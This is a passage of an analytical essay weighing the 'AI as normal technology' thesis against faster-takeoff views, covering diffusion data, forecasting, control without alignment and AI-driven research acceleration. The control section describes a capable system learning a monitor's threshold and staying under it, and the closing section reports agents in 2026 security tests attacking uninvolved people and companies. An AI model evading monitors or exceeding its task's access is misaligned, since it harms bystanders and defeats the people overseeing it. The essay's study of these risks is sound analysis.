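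AI can face a similar delay in offices. A law firm may use it to draft documents in a tenth of the time, but the court hears no more cases than before, and the other side's lawyers have the same software. The guide warns that in law and scientific research, competition can turn greater productivity into an arms race with little benefit to society. Institutions can also resist change for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

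Automating a job can also be harder than matching the skills it seems to require. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Narayanan noted that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He knew of no particular skill at which radiologists still outperform AI, and suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

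The comparison with factories is weakest where AI can fit into the existing organisation. A lawyer can consult a language model much as they would a paralegal, whereas an electric motor couldn't take instructions from a foreman. The AI Futures Project considers this ability to fit in the main reason AI is abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, in laws and other people's decisions, so a better system does not remove them. That answer is more convincing for a drug that needs a clinical trial than for a company's own paperwork.

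### Capability and power

Arguments about superintelligence often rank mice below chimpanzees, chimpanzees below people, and people far below future AI on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this ranking because they doubt that such a scale makes sense across species and think it measures the wrong thing. They think power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society.

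People have gained power mostly without changing biologically. Someone from the Stone Age had a brain much like ours but could not forecast an election, because they had no polls, statistics or writing. Human ability includes our tools and institutions, and AI is another tool that adds to it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI system with people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system alone is more intelligent than those people. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent because it relies on a ranking in which human ability stays fixed while machines surpass it.

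The AI Futures Project answered with a joke paper from 2017, which used the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has several dimensions, and nobody can say whether a person is larger than a snake that is 40 feet long and six inches wide, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

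*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to comparing AI with people who have AI, because every improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in "people with AI", and AI can never come out ahead. As a warning, the essay cites advanced chess, in which the human partners ended up adding nothing. A person with a program could still play at least as well as the program alone, but only if the person did not interfere.

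Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI beats people at chess, where fast calculation is decisive, but think most work is different. Narayanan distinguished three limits on human performance: how much we can compute, as in chess; how much room there is to improve, as in writing; and how much is known so far, as in medical research. AI has a decisive advantage only where the first limit applies. The proofs of 2026 suggest that mathematics, or much of it, belongs with chess, and that there are more exceptions than there seemed to be in 2025. Medical researchers still have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment.

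The distinction between capability and power holds up against these objections better than the claim of incoherence does. A system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove has no power over a bank until someone gives it access or it finds a way in. But capability can help a system obtain power. *AI is not normal technology* points out that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they do hire physicists, and an AI system with money could hire people too.

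### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying what it should do and supervising it. They reject two common ideas of how to keep it under control. One is to align the model so well that people can leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action, which brings back tool AI's problems of delays and people approving actions without reading them.

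"AI as Normal Technology" favors safeguards that engineers already use. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. If the system behaves unexpectedly, monitoring can alert people and circuit breakers can stop it automatically. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives a program only the access its task requires.

A hospital could apply all of these to a sepsis alarm. It could test the alarm on its own patients before switching it on, track the share of alerts that were false, and have the alarm shut off if that share passed a limit. It could let the alarm read medical records but not order drugs. None of these measures would depend on the alarm valuing patients' welfare.

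Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making language models less offensive and easier to sell. But a model that had to judge every user's intentions would need a lot of personal information, and giving it that information would break the principle of least privilege. In the guide they went further, writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expect the market to help, because businesses won't want poorly controlled, error-prone AI.

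The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. It doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. A good password and a spam filter stop ordinary criminals, but not a national intelligence service with a particular target. Spy agencies therefore secure their computers but also try hard to find out whether their own staff are loyal, which is closer to alignment.

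The two sides are imagining different failures. The sepsis alarm failed because of a design mistake, which it did not conceal from auditors. A circuit breaker that trips at a set reading works well against that kind of fault, but less well against a system that can learn where the limit is and has a reason to stay just under it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that limited access keeps even a clever system weak. That answer depends largely on whether organisations really limit access. The Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group of machine-learning practitioners, pointed out in 2025 that the essay leaves out almost all military AI, where secrecy and rivalry make it harder to check whether access is limited.

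### Predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that would count against their view of human ability if they proved wrong. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the difficulty of these tasks comes from chance, and that skilled people already perform close to the limit that chance allows.

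The usual way of scoring forecasts shows what that means. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. When the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second remains however good the forecast is. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a trained team says 60%. The team's average score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would get 0.21, so AI could improve on the team's score by only 0.01 at most.

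Alexander and his co-authors accepted that such a limit exists but saw no reason to put it at the human level. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and again with websites that combined many people's forecasts. At each point, someone could have thought the best performance so far was the limit.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better evidence would show that half of the candidates with a 70% chance really have a 90% chance, and the other half 50%. The best possible average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander suggests that for someone who understands enough, a question such as when AI will reach some milestone may depend very little on chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the limit moves as data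 improve, but expect people with simple tools to benefit from the same data.

By December 2026 AI had roughly caught up with skilled forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, though not by a significant margin. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with AI's answers to newer questions.

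Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputed how much this had to do with geopolitics. Its *Not So Fast* noted that the market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is mostly a matter of sports data. *The copier line* found that 442 entrants did worse than they would have by copying the market prices they were given with the questions, and that none did significantly better. The superforecasters' median didn't do significantly better either, so the results may reflect the benchmark more than AI.

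The forecasting site Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, putting a team of ten professionals against AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but chance could easily explain the difference. The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, just after the essay appeared, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he changed his mind and said the models were close.

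The forecasting prediction has not failed, since a tie isn't meaningful outperformance, but both sides would expect a tie at this point. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots improved quickly because they started far behind, and they should now level off near the best human forecasters. Alexander expects them to keep improving past that level. The next few tournaments should help show which view is right.

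The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes two experiments in which people earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a person or a language model tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes a false one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. In one experiment, the model persuaded more people than the paid humans did, towards both true and false answers. But the people it misled lost only a little money and thought they were choosing the right answer, so the result may not carry over to talking someone out of their savings.

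More serious harm has occurred outside experiments. *AI is not normal technology* says both predictions are already failing, and cites suicides that people have linked to long conversations with chatbots. The Austin ML Journal Club was thinking of similar cases when it said the prediction may underestimate how vulnerable some people are, especially teenagers. These cases are good evidence that chatbots can be dangerous to some users, but they don't show that AI is better at manipulation than a trained human, which is what the prediction denies. Researchers could hardly run an experiment to test that.

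### What "normal" came to mean

The September 2025 guide tried to correct a misunderstanding, encouraged by the title, that "normal" meant mundane or predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies too, and few people foresaw their effects on cities or politics. The popularity of AI companions had already surprised most observers, as had "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that people develop while talking to a chatbot that agrees with them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have conveyed what they were arguing against. One participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* still found the phrase "very liable to being misinterpreted".

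The guide also separated two arguments that many readers had combined. The economic argument is that better AI won't by itself remove the obstacles to using it. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. A reader can accept one and reject the other. For example, an economist may expect slow growth and still worry that a single badly controlled system could do great damage. The forty-year history of factory electrification is no reason to dismiss that worry.

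The emphasis changed again in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out its four-part worldview. They consider advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. They expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one.

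Kapoor and colleagues placed themselves between two groups. The first, which they noted includes both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, takes AI's potential seriously but ignores the obstacles to achieving it. The second knows the obstacles well but wants to keep existing institutions as they are. For example, the first group may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is right about the trials but should go on to ask whether testing could safely become faster.

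"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) treated slow institutions mainly as a reason to expect slow change. By late 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were also recommending reforms to speed those institutions up. If reformers succeed, AI will transform medicine sooner than the history of electricity would suggest, so the forecast that change will take decades depends partly on whether people follow that recommendation.

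### Slow change and deep change

*AI is not normal technology* accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI, and that a change can take fifty years and still be unlike any before it. Earlier technologies helped people act on what they had thought, whereas AI can do some of the thinking.

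This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from slow change that the result will be familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower. They assume that AI will follow the usual patterns of diffusion unless there is specific evidence otherwise. They decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could have predicted computers. Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for the law journal Jotwell in June 2026, thought the best thing about the phrase "normal technology" was that it puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will be unlike anything before.

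Slow change gives people time to respond, but they may not use it. Members of the Austin ML Journal Club worried that organisations could hand control to AI in small steps that each looked reasonable, until they could no longer do without it. The four stages would describe that process accurately without showing that anything was wrong.

### Whether anything could refute it

It is hard to see what could be evidence against the framing if fast and slow adoption, and small and large harms, all count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor invited this criticism by saying their thesis is "almost tautological" to many readers. They also said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, because it concerns what happens after a model exists.

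Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the thesis sounds empty only to people who already believe it. *AI 2027* contradicts it by describing AI that improves itself and then overcomes the obstacles outside the laboratory. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves that kind of self-improvement. In that case, they add, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything, not just a date. They have also been planning to measure when AI agents become able to have large effects in particular fields, which would test their claims about the remaining obstacles more strictly.

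The chain of causes would look wrong if AI transformed a heavily regulated industry within two or three years while that industry's laws, staff and organisation stayed much the same. It would also look wrong if a system that auditors had approved, with access limited to its task, regularly gained control of things outside that task. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would be more testable if they said how fast or how often such things would have to happen to count against it.

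### Watters on refusing the normal

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, thinks the framing makes AI sound too acceptable, whereas most of its critics think it makes AI sound too weak. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) noted that Narayanan and Kapoor had called their previous book *AI Snake Oil*, and asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal". Watters rejected the possibility that AI now worked as advertised and raised another, that people had grown used to being deceived.

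Watters thinks the word "normal" implies that progress is inevitable and that people can only adapt to what engineers produce. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in America after the Second World War and argued that corporate and military interests shaped which machines engineers built. In Watters's view, both "doomers" and people who call AI normal leave little room for refusing the technology.

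That is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they describe a long chain of causes to show that people can intervene at every stage. The guide even says that people who decide not to use AI may have rational reasons. But their vocabulary partly supports Watters. They call what slows AI "barriers" and "bottlenecks", and Narayanan's talk urged governments to promote diffusion. A school that decides after careful thought to teach writing without AI has made a choice about education, but on a chart of adoption it looks the same as a school that hasn't started using AI yet.

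Ohm, a friendlier critic, made a related complaint. He wanted Narayanan and Kapoor to say more about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful, and thought their later essays were less angry than their book. Narayanan did tell his World Bank audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", but the remedies Ohm found in the essays, such as research funding, early warning systems and more competition, were milder than that slogan.

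## How fast AI is spreading, and whether self-improving AI would change the pace

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In Gallup's survey of employees for the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. These figures are compatible because employees can use chatbots their company hasn't bought, and the 53% includes people who use AI only occasionally.

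How fast AI is spreading therefore depends on whether we count people with access to it, people who have used it, hours of use, or organisations that have changed how they work. When Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that the spread will take decades, they mainly mean changes in how organisations work, which a survey of users doesn't measure.

Many people may have access to an AI capability without using it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise is partly evidence against it, because the obstacle was having to choose the model from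 a menu, and OpenAI removed that step with one update.

Other obstacles are harder to remove. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but in 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

### Minutes saved per week

Narayanan used hours of use to estimate AI's effect on the economy in his World Bank talk, which was based on the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI in 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The calculation is

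gain in labour productivity ≈ share of work hours that AI assists × share of that time it saves.

If people use AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours and it saves a quarter of that time, the gain is 0.125% to 0.875% of all work hours. At the higher figure, someone who works 40 hours a week uses AI for 84 minutes and saves 21.

Gallup's 2026 figures allow a rough update, though they count people and not hours, so the hours have to be assumptions. Suppose AI assists a quarter of the work of the 16% who use it daily, and 2% of the work of the other 37% who use it at all. It then assists

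(0.16 × 0.25) + (0.37 × 0.02) ≈ 4.7%

of all work hours, and saving a quarter of that time raises productivity by about 1.2%. If AI assists half of the daily users' work, the gain is about 2.2%. Both results exceed Narayanan's range, and both are small for a technology that more than half of employees use. They are also totals since AI arrived, not yearly gains.

Some people already use AI much more than this. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. For a programmer who works 40 hours a week, the same formula gives a gain of 12.5% if the agent saves a quarter of the time spent with it, and more if it saves more. But programmers are a small part of the workforce, so even a large gain among them adds little to the national figure.

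The least certain number in the calculation is the time saved. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build, in one hour, an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken ten. The researcher would never have made the chart without AI, and it may be worth only two hours of their usual work. In that case, AI has gained them one hour rather than the nine suggested by the difference in building time.

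An experiment should give a firmer answer than a survey, but experiments have become harder to run. In August 2025 METR (2026) began one that compared developers' work with and without AI. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Although the refusals made the measurement of AI's benefit unreliable, they are good evidence that some programmers have changed how they work.

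Company profits show less change. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. A useful technology may not raise profits if competitors adopt it too and customers get the benefit as lower prices. But even a small effect counts in this measure, so the share would probably have risen if companies were reorganising around AI on a large scale.

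### More code, but not as much more software

AI has spread furthest in software, so software is a good place to look for obstacles that arise after people adopt a tool. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) gave an explanation that fits these numbers. He thought AI had sped up little of a software team's work besides writing and debugging code, which he estimated was only about a third of the total. Before coding, the team has to understand customers and plan what to build. Afterward, it has to test the software, fit it into customers' systems and understand it well enough to take responsibility for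 it.

If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast, which is what a rise of 180% would mean, the whole job becomes

1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/2.8) ≈ 1.27

times as fast, a gain of 27%. The close match with the 30% rise in releases is partly luck, since 180% was the top of the range and a third is a rough estimate. But it shows how a very large change in one activity can produce a modest change in what reaches users. The gap would narrow if agents also learned to test and maintain software reliably, and that is work AI companies are trying to automate.

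Reliability is one reason they find this difficult. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might handle the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company could give the first agent those tasks and keep the rest for people, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. Narayanan noted that standard tests give both agents the same score. When his group measured models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

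### Fast deployment and slow diffusion

Scott Alexander and his co-authors think AI is spreading quickly because its boldest users don't wait for their institutions. Historical comparisons give some support to the claim that it is spreading quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, whose 2024 survey produced the 40% figure, found that Americans took up generative AI faster than they had the personal computer or the internet. About 20% of adults used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model, compared with about 40% who used generative AI after two years. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their original essay that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. Generative AI's early growth also relied on people already owning computers and phones, which had taken decades to spread.

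Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than user counts, because people rarely keep paying out of curiosity alone. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. That is very fast diffusion among paying customers, but revenue doesn't show how many customers there are, and a few industries that use agents heavily could account for much of it.

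Narayanan and Kapoor answer the case for fast adoption by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to learn what it is good for and change their work. A popular chart compares ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, with Netflix and Facebook, which took far longer. But Netflix required a subscription, and Facebook was of little use until a person's friends had joined. ChatGPT then took about another year to reach 200 million users. Threads, a social network from Facebook's parent company, initially grew as fast as ChatGPT had but then disappointed.

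They also changed their minds about why AI's arrival feels so sudden. At first they blamed a bias that makes any current change seem larger than past ones. Later they found a better explanation by comparing AI with the internet. In the 1990s a family might hear about the internet, wait years for computers to become cheaper, and try it at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. By the time the family paid for a connection, they had some practice. Today each new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people keep having to decide immediately whether to use it, though they usually decide not to.

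The distinction between deployment and diffusion is sound, but how much it matters depends on who has to agree to a change. The two are nearly the same for a freelance programmer, who can install an agent in the morning and work differently by the afternoon. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Anthropic found that the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled in the months after late 2025. In a hospital, deployment and diffusion can be years apart.

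### How AI could speed up its own development

AI laboratories are more like the freelancer than the hospital, because they build the agents, employ people who are keen to use them, and need nobody's permission to change how they do research. This matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed up development further. The companies are preparing for it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it.

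The loop can run away or die out. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research r times faster, but finding the next improvement takes d times more work. If the first step takes a time T, the step after n further generations takes

T × (d/r)ⁿ.

Suppose the first improvement takes six months (T) and each improvement makes research twice as fast (r = 2). If each improvement takes 1.5 times the work of the one before, the steps take 6 months, 4.5 months, 3.4 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many there are. If each takes three times the work, the steps take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing a growing share of the research. Real laboratories would also run into shortages of chips and electricity, which this formula leaves out. Still, the formula shows that the two sides have to measure whether AI speeds up research faster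 than research gets harder.

### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Scott Alexander was surprised that the essay *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement, which his own view depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove external limits by improving its own design.

Medicine is their clearest example. An AI that rapidly improved itself might soon propose a better cancer drug, but testing a treatment can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. In his keynote, Narayanan added obstacles in other fields. Much of what lawyers and doctors know has never been written down, so no model can learn it from text. Companies have to connect AI to old software. Laws forbid some uses that would be productive, often for good reasons. He expected people to overcome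 these obstacles over a couple of decades, even if the models never improved again.

Translation is a good test of this argument because AI became good at it early. Narayanan said that AI had nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago, yet their employment has remained more or less stable. He suggested that cheaper translation leads people to have more things translated.

He also distinguished recursive self-improvement from humanlike intelligence, an economy transformed by AI, and superintelligence, which people tend to conflate with it. None of the four guarantees another. Even the claim that an AI had built its successor could mean very different things. At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes to its own design, and software tests them and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have had programs that do something similar for years. At the other extreme, AI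 replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. Narayanan expected early self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can easily score, such as speed, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to score.

Progress in the lab could reduce some of these obstacles more than he suggests. He lists reliability among the problems that nobody will solve in the lab, but an agent's consistency depends partly on its model, which a lab can train to be more consistent. A much more capable AI could also shorten the work around a clinical trial, for instance by choosing better drugs to test so that fewer trials fail, though it could not make patients respond to a drug any sooner.

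In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework applies even if AI learns to improve itself, but they conceded in a footnote that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. These statements are slightly at odds, but they can be reconciled if Narayanan and Kapoor expect the framework to survive self-improvement, only less confidently. It is therefore important to know whether self-improvement has begun.

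### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as they had before AI agents. It cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a July note, METR (2026) explained how the same eightfold rise in code output could mean different things for research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each week coding. In one case, AI makes coding 23 times faster, and the researcher cuts it to about 17% of the week. Code output rises about eightfold (23 × 0.17/0.5), and the time left for everything else rises from 50% of the week to 83%. In another case, AI makes coding only five times faster, but extra code is so valuable that the researcher now spends 80% of the week on it. Output again rises eightfold (5 × 0.8/0.5), so counting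 lines of code can't distinguish the two cases, but the time left for everything else falls from 50% to 20%. METR calculates that the first kind of case requires a coding speed-up of at least 23 times.

METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

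The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the acceleration smaller than it looks, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

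METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions add up, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, rather than 2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers reported signs that this might soon change.

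This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has started, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate r and d. The public figures also cover only well-specified tasks, where Narayanan expected self-improvement to work first, so a doubling on those tasks doesn't contradict him.

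The finding surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic had been more cautious in August. According to Benzinga (2026), its risk report said that AI made research significantly faster but probably did not double its speed, and that the company's tests were becoming too easy to show further gains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

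Anthropic has a further threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which it will have met when overall progress is twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) read METR's report as showing that this had already happened. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

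One doubling shows that AI can speed up research, but we would need to measure whether the next doubling comes sooner to know if the gains compound. Mowshowitz reads the report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason for concern, but not finding such obstacles is weaker evidence than showing that none exist, especially as readers can't see Anthropic's own analysis of bottlenecks.

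### Google's report and the new forecasts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt, a news site, reported that about 88% of code changes at the company still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google credited its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

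Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the AI helped researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself.

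His remark and the report may not conflict. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up the whole process if research has become harder at the same rate, or if people take just as long on the remaining steps. In the formula, r and d would then be about equal. The laboratory's pace may also have changed since it gathered the data for the report. The report is better evidence about speed because it assesses the whole process, while a chief executive describing a run of successful products has reasons to give a favorable account.

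Anthropic and Google may also differ in how far they have adopted recursive self-improvement. If so, it is more like a practice that laboratories adopt at different times than a threshold that the field crosses on a particular day. That would be odd support for the normal technology framing, since even this technology would be spreading unevenly among the companies that make it.

Forecasters have mostly followed the evidence from Anthropic. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made its forecasts much earlier in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down a lot. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at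 virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecasts add little independent support for that estimate.

Forecasters who expected fast progress in AI's abilities have a good record. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026, and much of it came true. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but they say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. One scenario is a small sample, but it is a rare case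 in which the same person forecast both technical and social change at the same time.

### Telling fast research from fast social change

If Anthropic's pace of research doubled again in 2027, as measured on tasks its models haven't already mastered, that would be strong evidence of recursive self-improvement. It would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that the field was nowhere near it, but not against their view of diffusion. Testing that view would require data from outside the laboratories on the share of work hours that AI assists, software releases and downloads, and company profits. If these continued on their earlier trends while research doubled in speed, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of external bottlenecks would have passed its hardest test so far.

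A flat line can mislead, however, because social change takes time even when it is on its way. Researchers could measure the delay between when AI first became able to do some job well, such as preparing a tax return, and when a fifth of firms in that trade had reorganised around it. If the delay fell from eight years for abilities that appeared in 2023 to two years for abilities that appeared in 2027, better AI would be removing obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor consider external. They could still be right about the chain of causes, even if the change took less time than the decades they expect.

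The comparison needs to allow for changes in the law. If a government shortened drug trials in 2028 and new medicines reached patients sooner, much of the speedup would be due to the reform. A fairer test would compare countries with the same AI and different rules. Institutions would be determining the pace if medicines arrived sooner only in the countries that had changed their rules, whereas AI would be determining it if they arrived sooner everywhere.

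Narayanan's group is testing how far AI can replace researchers. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have worked on for months without yet publishing their work. The agents can't look up the answer, and the people who know the problem best judge the agents' results. Some of the problems are open-ended, so success requires judgement about what to try. If agents did well on both these problems and benchmarks, self-improvement would no longer seem limited to work that a computer can score. It would still be unclear how quickly anyone outside a laboratory would use the results.

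None of these measures of adoption is a good guide to harm, since an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for an organisation to change. They are also little help in judging whether change is desirable. Williams, who has some sympathy with the sceptics, points out that their best arguments are about speed and scale. These arguments give reason to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven superintelligence and more gradual social change than the AI Futures Project does, but not a different direction. A country that reached the same point in 2050 instead of 2030 would have twenty more years to prepare.

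## What autonomous agents did in 2026 and how each framing explains it

By mid-2026 companies were letting AI agents work for days without anyone choosing their steps. In July OpenAI started several large experiments that ran tens of thousands of agents at once. During two security tests that month, one at OpenAI and one at a British government institute, agents attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Investigators later read what the agents had written as they worked, so we can apply all the framings to the same events.

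### How long agents can work, and how reliably

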